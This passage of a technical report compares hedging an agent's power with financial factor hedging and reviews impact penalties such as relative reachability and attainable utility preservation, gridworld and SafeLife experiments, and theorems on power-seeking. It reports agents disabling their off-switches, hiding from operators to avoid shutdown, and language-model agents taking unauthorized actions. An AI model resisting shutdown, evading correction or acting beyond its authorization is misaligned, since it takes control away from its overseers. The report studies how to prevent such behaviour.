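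In return, the designer gives up the guarantee of zero covariance. An agent that loses power by accident is also charged for regaining it, even if it only wants to return to where it was. For a goal with a negative exposure, $k$ is negative, which turns the charge into a bonus for every gain with no deduction for losses. An agent could then walk back and forth between home and the station, collecting the bonus on each outward trip, like the agent on the bicycle. The designer should therefore never let $k$ fall below zero in a one-sided charge.

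### One choice among four states

If the agent in the four-state example chooses a state once and then acts on its goal, its fully hedged score for each state is the residual from the regression, since the intercept is the same for every state.

| Goal | Hedge ratio | Best states without a hedge | Best state with a full hedge | Choice between only {a} and {a, b, c, d}, fully hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
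| a | −0.4 | {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c, d} (0.4) | {a, b, c, d} (0.4 against 0.1) |
| b | 1.2 | {a, b}, {b, c, d}, {a, b, c, d} | {a, b} (0.4) | {a, b, c, d} (−0.2 against −0.3) |
| c | 1.6 | {b, c, d}, {a, b, c, d} | {b, c, d} (0.3) | {a} (0.1 against −0.1) |

The hedge works well for goal b. An unhedged agent is indifferent between three states from which it can reach outcome b, while a hedged agent picks {a, b}, which has half the power of {a, b, c, d} and serves the goal just as well. But the full hedge isn't needed for this, because any positive penalty on power would break the tie in the same way.

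Goal c is more worrying. If all four states are available, the agent picks {b, c, d} and can still reach c. If only {a} and {a, b, c, d} are available, it picks {a}, from which it can't reach c. Outcome c is available only where power is high, so the regression attributes most of its value to power, and the hedge removes that part. The agent prefers {a} to {a, b, c, d} once the hedge ratio exceeds 4/3, so a hedge of up to about 83 percent of the exposure would have kept the agent useful.

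Investors have the same problem, which *Custom v. Standardized Risk Models* (Kakushadze and Liew, 2014) calls "inadvertent alpha neutralization". A fund may favour small companies because it expects them to do well. If it then applies a standard risk model that includes company size as a factor, the model pushes the portfolio back towards large companies and removes the intended bet. The paper's remedy is a custom model without that factor.

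The nearest equivalent for an agent is to leave the task's goal out of the power average. This helps only a little in the example, because the same states reach both c and d, so d still stands in for c. When power is averaged over goals a, b and d, goal c has an exposure of 1.5, and the fully hedged scores of {a} and {a, b, c, d} are equal.

For goal a, the negative hedge ratio rewards power, so an agent that was indifferent between three states now prefers {a, b, c, d}. The agent is power-neutral by definition, because its score has zero covariance with power over the four states, yet it still chooses the state with the most power. A designer who wants the agent to seek less power should set negative hedge ratios to zero and perhaps add a small penalty on power.

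### Hedging the hedge

So far, the hedge has targeted the original goal's exposure to power. But once the designer changes the reward to $R(s) - hP(s)$, the agent has a new goal with its own attainable utility and its own exposure to power. That exposure is generally not zero, because the regression subtracts power from the value of the best plan for the old goal, while the agent looks for the best plan for the new one.

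The beach lover with $h = 1$ shows how large the gap can be. From the station, it can average 0.5 per hour by going straight to the beach. From home, the average is 0.35, because the hour at the station scores −1 and has a weight of one tenth. The average is 0.5 from the beach, −0.5 from the museum and 0 from the depot. Regressing these five averages on power gives an exposure of about 0.51, so a full hedge removes only half of the original exposure.

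The obvious response is to measure the new exposure, add it to the hedge ratio and train the agent again:

| Correction | Hedge ratio | Exposure of the new objective | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | Beach |
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.51 | Beach |
| 2nd | 1.51 | 0.26 | Beach |
| 3rd | 1.78 | 0.13 | Beach |
| 4th | 1.91 | 0.07 | Beach |
| 5th | 1.98 | 0.04 | Beach |
| 6th | 2.01 | 0.03 | Depot |

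The sixth correction ruins the agent without reducing the exposure to zero. The exposure reaches its minimum of about 0.025 at a hedge ratio of exactly 2, where the beach and the depot are equally good, and then rises again. Power helps even an agent that is penalized for having it, because the agent can reach the depot from the station in an hour, whereas an agent stuck at the museum keeps being penalized for the power it has there.

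One way to avoid all this is to make the agent short-sighted. As Turner and colleagues note, an optimal policy at a discount factor of zero picks the next state with the highest reward. The agent places no value on what it could do from there, so it has no reason to seek power, and the formula $k = h\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives a charge of zero. But a short-sighted agent can't do any task that needs a preparatory step. A short-sighted beach lover, for example, never leaves home, because neither an hour at home nor an hour at the station brings any reward.

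### Exact and approximate neutrality

Investors also find that optimization can undo a hedge. Kakushadze (2014), in *Mean-Reversion and Optimization*, warns against using a regression to remove a factor from expected returns and then optimizing the residuals. Suppose three shares each have a beta of 1, and the regression suggests holdings of +$2,000, −$1,000 and −$1,000, so their market exposures cancel. An optimizer that also considers risk will shrink the holdings of volatile shares. If the first share has four times the variance of each of the others, and the optimizer divides each holding by its relative variance, the holdings become +$500, −$1,000 and −$1,000, which is a net bet against the market.

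According to Kakushadze and Liew, regression makes a portfolio exactly neutral to a factor, while optimization makes it only approximately neutral. Optimization balances the factor's risk against the risks specific to each share, so it leaves some exposure when removing it would make the portfolio worse overall. The larger the factor's risk is relative to the share-specific risks, the closer the result is to that of regression.

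The same thing happened with the beach lover. The remainder's exposure was exactly zero when the designer calculated it, and 0.51 once an agent optimized for it. Investors can fix this problem by making neutrality a constraint inside the optimization, as Kakushadze shows. This wouldn't work in the village with a single hedge ratio, because no ratio brings the exposure to zero. A training process that kept raising the ratio until the exposure reached zero would never stop, and the agent would end up at the depot.

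A tolerance is more realistic. If the designer accepts any exposure up to 0.05, a hedge ratio of 1.95 is enough, and the agent still goes to the beach. But 1.95 is uncomfortably close to 2, the ratio at which the beach stops being worthwhile, and outside a toy example nobody would know that threshold. A ratio of 1.5 would leave an exposure of about 0.27 but a much wider margin for error.

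## Impact penalties as partial hedges

AI researchers have been developing impact penalties based on attainable utility since at least 2018. The penalties are meant to prevent side effects, which are harmful changes that the reward function doesn't cover. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as fast as possible. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will break it. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would also have to foresee every other kind of damage. Banning irreversible changes wouldn't work either, because an agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs.

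An impact penalty charges the agent for the overall difference it makes. At each step the agent receives

$$R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}, s^{\text{base}}_{t+1}),$$

where $s^{\text{base}}$ is the baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The distance $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the little time the agent saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

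Krakovna and colleagues write two of the main distances in one general form:

$$d(s, s^{\text{base}}) = \sum_i w_i\, f\left(V_i(s^{\text{base}}) - V_i(s)\right).$$

Here $V_i$ is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal $i$, $w_i$ is the goal's weight, and $f$ turns each loss or gain into a penalty. A hedge also has this form if $f(x) = -x$ and the weights match the goal distribution. The sum is then the power of the actual state minus the power of the baseline state, and $\lambda$ is the hedge ratio. As long as the agent can't influence the baseline, it then doesn't affect which plan is best, because it shifts every plan's score by the same amount. Actual impact penalties use an $f$ that is never negative, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another, and the baseline matters a great deal.

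### Relative reachability

The simplest distance asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, asks how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

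$$d_{RR}(s, s^{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\left(\rho(s^{\text{base}}, y) - \rho(s, y),\, 0\right).$$

The sum runs over all $|S|$ states. The reachability $\rho(x,y)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, shrinks with each step the agent needs to reach $y$ from $x$, and is 0 if the agent can't reach $y$.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two distances in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even if the box can be pushed back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The simple distance is therefore the same for both pushes, and agents trained with it put the box in the corner. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer path,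 because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

This penalty is based on a form of power, averaged over the goals of reaching each state. But the agent is penalized only for losing options, not for gaining them. This gives it a reason to keep the power it has but no reason to avoid acquiring more, roughly as a negative hedge ratio would. $\lambda$ is also chosen without regard to the task's exposure to power. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent.

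### Interference and offsetting

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but the world also changes by itself. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state that contains the sushi, so it gets a penalty for something it didn't do. Agents with this baseline learned to take the sushi off the belt, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

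The inaction baseline fixes the problem because it is the outcome that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and does not specify how well the agent should perform.

However, the inaction baseline creates a new problem called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every step with an intact vase counts as impact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. All the penalties on absolute changes led to this behaviour in the experiments.

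A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each effect, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the effect later. In the village with the railway station, doing nothing means staying put, so a hedge with this baseline is the same as the previous section's penalty on changes in power.

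The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this isn't always enough. In its example, an agent opens a door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but the total penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no incentive to close it.

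One recommendation is to measure impact against a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and to prevent harmful offsetting through the task reward. For example, a designer could reward the agent for every step the vase is safe instead of once for rescuing it. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no impact relative to that baseline.

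### Rewards for future tasks

The 2020 paper derives a penalty from the reason side effects matter, which is that we may want the agent to do something else later. At each step, the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ and the agent faces a new task, which is to reach some randomly chosen state. Before the current task ends, the agent therefore receives an auxiliary reward of

$$\lambda (1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s),$$

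where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$. The sum is average attainable utility, or power. This is a hedge with the sign reversed, because the designer adds a multiple of power to the reward instead of subtracting it. Krakovna and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the largest value that still allowed the agent to complete its current task.

A reward for power encourages interference. The paper defines an interference incentive as present when, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Suppose the world drifts irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and let $F(s)$ be the probability of a task in state $s$. The agent has an incentive to interfere when $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds even if tasks in state 1 are 99 times as likely as tasks in state 0.

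The remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have been impossible anyway. An imaginary second agent follows the baseline policy, and the real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have completed it. In a deterministic environment, the credit for each task is the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(s^{\text{base}})$. Since the real agent can't change $V_i(s^{\text{base}})$, rewarding the smaller value has the same effect as penalizing the shortfall $\max(V_i(s^{\text{base}}) - V_i(s), 0)$, which is relative reachability again. Krakovna and colleagues proved that an agent with this reward never has a reason to interfere in deterministic environments. The proof doesn't cover random events, and they give the example of a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should let the person knock over the vase in those cases and avoid breaking it in the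 rest, which requires knowing what the person would have done this time.

In the sushi grid, agents that computed the reward exactly interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network approximated the reward, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

By the same definition, an ordinary hedge also creates a reason to interfere, but in the opposite direction. If the beach lover's task reward is zero and the hedge still penalizes power, the best plan is to leave home and take the train to the depot, where power is 0. An impact penalty with the stepwise baseline can't have this effect, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

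Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, arrive at a reward for power by a similar route. Their agent doesn't know its true reward function, but has a probability $p$ of learning it at each step. Until then, the best policy maximizes

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s,\gamma)],$$

which trades the average reward against average attainable utility. They compare it to a taxi driver without a passenger, who waits somewhere with many likely customers nearby. But they also warn that an agent that maximizes its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it. Protecting the agent's options helps to prevent side effects, and it can work against the aim of limiting the agent's power.

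### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that applies to gains as well as losses. They call it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_N$, often at random, and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

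$Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the attainable utility of each goal, and the denominator puts this on a common scale.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because people have to be able to correct it. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators *increases* its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

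The penalty differs from a hedge mainly because it uses absolute values. Suppose an agent in the four-state example can move between states or stay where it is, and the four goals are its auxiliary goals, weighted equally. The table leaves out the denominator.

| Move | Change in power | Average absolute change (AUP) | Average loss (as in relative reachability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} to {a, b} | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
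| {a, b} to {b, c, d} | +0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {a, b, c, d} to {a} | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A hedge penalizes a change in the agent's options from {a} to {a, b} as much as a change from {a, b} to {b, c, d}. AUP penalizes the second change three times as much as the first, because it counts both the two options gained and the one lost. When the agent gives up three options, a hedge rewards it with 0.75 per unit of hedge ratio, while AUP penalizes it.

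Krakovna and colleagues noticed the weakness of net measures in 2018, when they considered penalizing losses of empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how many states an agent can reliably reach. An agent could make one set of states unreachable and another set reachable without changing its empowerment. A hedge has the same weakness because it only removes exposure to power, so a designer who also wants to keep the agent from breaking vases needs a separate penalty for that.

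The average absolute change equals the size of the net change in power unless some goals gain while others lose, in which case it is larger. If all goals rose and fell together, AUP would penalize every change in power, whether an increase or a decrease.

AUP also uses one $\lambda$ for every task. The exposures in the four-state example are −0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.6, so a single hedge ratio of 1 would leave exposures of −1.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. An investor makes the same mistake by matching a hedge to the dollar value of a position instead of its risk. Turner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as loosely expressing how far the designer thinks the task reward may be wrong, which is different from how much the task depends on power. The advantage of a single $\lambda$ is that the designer doesn't have to estimate exposures, and the penalty never becomes a reward for power when a goal has a negative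 exposure.

The two methods also fail differently when the coefficient is too large. If the impact penalty in the village uses the beach and museum goals as auxiliary goals and the stepwise baseline without the denominator, and measures changes in the same units as POWER, the beach lover's penalty is $0.1\lambda$ for walking to the station. The penalty for taking the train to the beach is $0.5\lambda$, because doing so rules out the museum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for the whole trip is $0.1\lambda + 0.9 \times 0.5\lambda = 0.55\lambda$, and the trip earns 8.1. The beach lover therefore stays at home if $\lambda$ is above about 14.7. The penalty for going to the depot would be even larger, whereas too large a hedge ratio makes the depot the best destination.

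### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small grids, each with one tempting side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. They gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. In the off-switch grid, the episode ended unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps, so the best outcome there was to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

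| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, no simulation of delayed effects | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
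| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, as Turner and colleagues' argument predicts. The version without simulation also disabled it, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it now is small. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty before scaling is 1 instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor they used.

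In this comparison, relative reachability used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized absolute changes, so the results reflect those two choices more than reachability itself. Later experiments by Krakovna and colleagues fit this view, since relative reachability and the attainable utility measure both did well across the sushi, vase and box grids when they used the stepwise baseline.

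Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary goals in the crate grid and found that five random ones were enough. An agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero. The scaled penalty was then exactly $\lambda$, so the agent's reward for success was $1-\lambda$.

### SafeLife

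The grids had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent can move, create cells and destroy them. It earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points to the score.

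Random rewards for each state would take far too long to learn in levels this large, so Turner and colleagues used a single learned auxiliary reward. The agent acted at random for the first 100,000 steps, and they used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation and tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each observation to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. During the next million steps, another network learned to estimate the attainable utility of that reward. The agent then trained on its main task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, for all 5 million steps without a penalty. On one task, append-still, all agents trained for an extra million steps.

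Turner and colleagues usually generated four sets of eight levels per task, trained each type of agent five times on each set, and tested the agents on their training levels.

| Task | Job | AUP's reward compared with plain PPO | AUP's side effects compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
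| append-spawn | Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

The append-spawn result is the most impressive, since a penalty might be expected to lower the agent's reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have sped up learning by acting as a hint. On prune-still-easy, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects. A much cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start, did better there and on append-still, though its agents earned less reward. It failed on append-spawn, where cells change on their own, and its agents usually earned nothing.

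They also varied the settings on append-still-easy. Every version of AUP had a lower side-effect score than plain PPO. Using more auxiliary goals unexpectedly didn't help, and performance was poor with more than two. Raising the final $\lambda$ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. This matches the village example, where too large a penalty keeps the beach lover at home.

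Turner and colleagues explain the success of a single auxiliary goal by conjecturing that optimal values are heavily correlated across reward functions. If so, destroying a pattern would lower the attainable utility of most goals at once, and measuring it for almost any one of them could reveal the damage. In this report's terms, goals would share a strong power factor, and one goal would be a usable proxy for it, much as one large, typical share can roughly track the market.

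The evidence that auxiliary goals share a common factor is mixed. If each goal reflected that factor plus its own noise, averaging over eight goals should track the factor better than using one, as an index tracks the market better than a single share does. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner et al., 2020) found the opposite, but this may simply be due to training problems, since auxiliary rewards based on more detailed encodings were harder to learn. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that this difficulty makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer encoding from that of a badly learned value function. Another pointed out that several of the main results overlapped heavily. The paper also tested a random auxiliary reward without an autoencoder. It removed 48 percent of the side effects on the append-spawn task but reduced them only slightly elsewhere, so the choice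 of auxiliary goal mattered.

### Penalizing another agent's power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a different kind of power. They study teams of agents, where efficient teamwork can leave everyone dependent on one member. They define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected return by acting against it for a single step:

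$$\text{power}_{j \to i}(s) = U_i(s; \pi) - \min_{a_j} U_i(s; a_j, \pi).$$

$U_i(s;\pi)$ is $i$'s expected return if everyone follows their usual policies $\pi$, so the baseline is $j$'s normal behaviour. The second term is the same return with $j$'s next action replaced by the worst one for $i$. If all of $j$'s actions are equally bad for $i$, $j$ has no power over $i$. Each agent's objective is its task return minus $\lambda$ times the power of others over it, summed over all steps.

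In Li and Dennis's simplest example, a player chooses between a safe move worth 2 and a risky move worth 3, which an opponent could reduce to 0. Under the objective, the risky move is worth $3 - 3\lambda$, so the player chooses the safe one when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. Li and Dennis also prove that there is always an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent makes the best trade-off given what the others do.

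One test of the method was a cooking game for two agents. The team can make nine soups if one agent uses a shared pot, but its partner can then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both agents use their own pots, which are farther away, the team makes eight. Agents trained directly on the combined objective, with the penalty on power weighted at $\lambda = 0.25$, gave up about 10 percent of the task reward, while their partners' power over them fell by about 60 percent. In a version where mixing ingredients causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points, agents trained the same way avoided the risk with a similar loss of reward.

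This penalty is closer to a limit on dependence on one supplier than to a market hedge. It can even increase an agent's power, in this report's sense, because an agent that relies less on its partners can do more by itself. If one partner were a person who could switch the agent off, the penalty would give the agent a reason to escape that person's control. A designer who wants to limit an AI agent's power would have to measure its influence over people instead.

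### Recent work

Impact penalties address a problem that is still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2 percent of runs, the model did something unauthorized, such as contacting the wrong person. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent.

Recent papers on language-model agents often penalize specific harms instead of general changes in attainable utility. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking rules, such as the requirement to check a precondition before acting. Violations fell to nearly zero while task success stayed high, and on one benchmark the agents took about three times as many productive actions as agents trained only on outcomes. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. Penalizing this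 harm reduced its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 percent in scenarios designed as traps, but also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. These penalties are easier to apply than AUP when the designer knows what to forbid, but they don't measure power and so can't hedge it.

Some researchers still build on the older methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only losses, a choice the off-switch test had shown to be risky. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both AUP and future-task rewards protect the agent's own options, and proposes a constraint that protects people's futures instead.

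The most direct successor to AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limitations of the original. It requires the optimal values of all the auxiliary goals, it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline action, but replaces attainable utilities with any scores that overseers give to the agent's options. The overseers can be smaller language models. After each step, the method updates the coefficient,

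$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows after harmful steps and shrinks after safe ones.

A fixed coefficient can be a problem when the risk of harm changes over time. In a grid where harm is likely in summer and unlikely in winter, an AUP agent with $\lambda = 0.2$ still waited for up to 33 steps in a row in winter. At about the same overall violation rate, the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. Overman and Bayati also tested it on two MACHIAVELLI games. In one, a 15 percent target reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. In the other, a 10 percent target reduced it from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward.

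Investors who hedge market risk update their betas as new data arrive, aiming for zero exposure to the market. Overman and Bayati also update their penalty coefficient, but they aim for an acceptable rate of observed harm. The penalty would therefore weaken over time if an agent gained power without causing any harm.

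## Whether many goals share one power factor

A hedge against power makes sense only if power moves the attainable utilities of many goals together. If different goals depend on quite different things, a designer can still compute average attainable utility and subtract it, but the average won't represent a common factor. The best-known evidence for a common factor is a set of theorems showing that power is useful for most goals. These theorems are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show how many goals benefit from power but not how much each one gains.

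### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small graph. An agent starts at a fork, where it can go left, go right or shut down for good. Each side leads to a room with a top square and a bottom square, and the agent can't return to the fork. In the right-hand room it can stay in either square indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can stay in the bottom square but has to leave the top one after one step.

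Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in the bottom-left square and 0 elsewhere. The agent should go left. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, square for square, the agent should go right. The swap has this effect on every goal that favours left, because the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one. But the swap doesn't always turn a goal that favours right into one that favours left. For example, a goal that gives a reward of 1 in both top squares favours right, because the agent can stay in the top square there, and swapping the rewards leaves this goal unchanged.

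Turner and colleagues use this pairing to define "most". They take any reward function and list all the versions that shuffle the same rewards among the states. In every such list, going right is better in at least as many versions as going left is. They also prove that, under most goal distributions, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's.

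Few real environments contain such exact copies. The condition is easier to meet when an agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, because only its possible long-run outcomes matter. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while avoiding it leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost.

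### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes: the player dies, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

| Goal | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best result if the player survives |
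|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Survival is better for four goals, and death is better for two. The general theorem is about an agent's settings, such as its reward function. Suppose that whenever a setting leads the agent to choose A, $n$ rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose B, and that no two rearrangements produce the same new setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable, a term that excludes an agent that always chooses death whatever its settings.

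Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over the screen at step 1,000 lead a capable agent to leave the room. DQN, an early deep learning method, never learned to leave, so no change to its reward could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, is more retargetable. They speculate that the pattern is general, and that better training methods will therefore produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power.

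But one of their retargetable agents ignores its goal and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random. It survives two times in three because two of the outcomes involve survival. It doesn't value anything, so its behaviour can't be evidence that the values of different goals are correlated.

### Counting goals and measuring gains

Suppose a designer draws each outcome's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can settle in the best of $n$ outcomes then gets $n/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. For 10 goals in 11, the agent does better with ten outcomes to choose from than with one different outcome, and the same share holds for a hundred outcomes against ten different ones. But power, measured by the average reward, rises by 0.41 in the first comparison and by only 0.08 in the second.

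Counting the goals that favor each option can even rank the options in the opposite order from power. Suppose one option gives three equally weighted goals attainable utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first option is better for two of the three goals, but its power is 0.4, compared with 0.67 for the second. Turner and colleagues likewise write that the probability of an action being optimal reflects something like the median of optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. They also give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

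Their theorem on POWER also compares only two states at a time. Most goal distributions may give shutdown less POWER than the left-hand room, and most may give the left-hand room less than the right-hand one, but these need not be the same distributions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the one distribution a designer picks will rank all three states in the expected order.

In the example of the six Pac-Man goals, the count and the common factor differ widely. The example has five situations: before the player chooses, after the player has escaped the ghost, and each of the three outcomes. Average attainable utility is 10 before the choice, 8.3 after the escape and 5 in each outcome. Regressing each goal's attainable utility on power gives an exposure of 0.75 for goals 1 and 2 and 1.125 for the other four. Power explains 30 percent of the variance.

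The first principal component explains 39 percent of the variance, and the next three explain 33, 27 and 1 percent. No single factor dominates, even though goals that favor survival outnumber those that favor death by two to one. The first component mostly separates death from everything else, and the second separates the cherry from the apple. The third is the most like power, with a correlation of 0.88.

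### The dispute about instrumental convergence

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether agents will seek power. A hedge depends on a slightly different question, whether many goals share one power factor, but several of the philosophers' arguments bear on it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent whose goals we know almost nothing about. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences, except that the agent can't be indifferent to everything. Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between a more powerful position and a less powerful one:

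- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- *Strict*: it is more likely to choose it.
- *Absolute*: it chooses it with probability 1.

An agent's options in a position are a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Convergence is strict if one position offers every lottery that another does and more. It is absolute if the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction. An agent might extend its range this way by acquiring more money, energy or computing power, if these raise its chance of success whatever it wants.

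Absolute convergence, where all goals rank the states in the same order, helps a hedge because no goal can then have a negative exposure to power. The help is limited because goals can still gain from power by very different amounts. Suppose one goal has attainable utilities of 0, 0.01 and 1 in three states, and another has 0, 0.99 and 1. Both goals rank the states in the same order, but the correlation between their utilities is only about 0.5.

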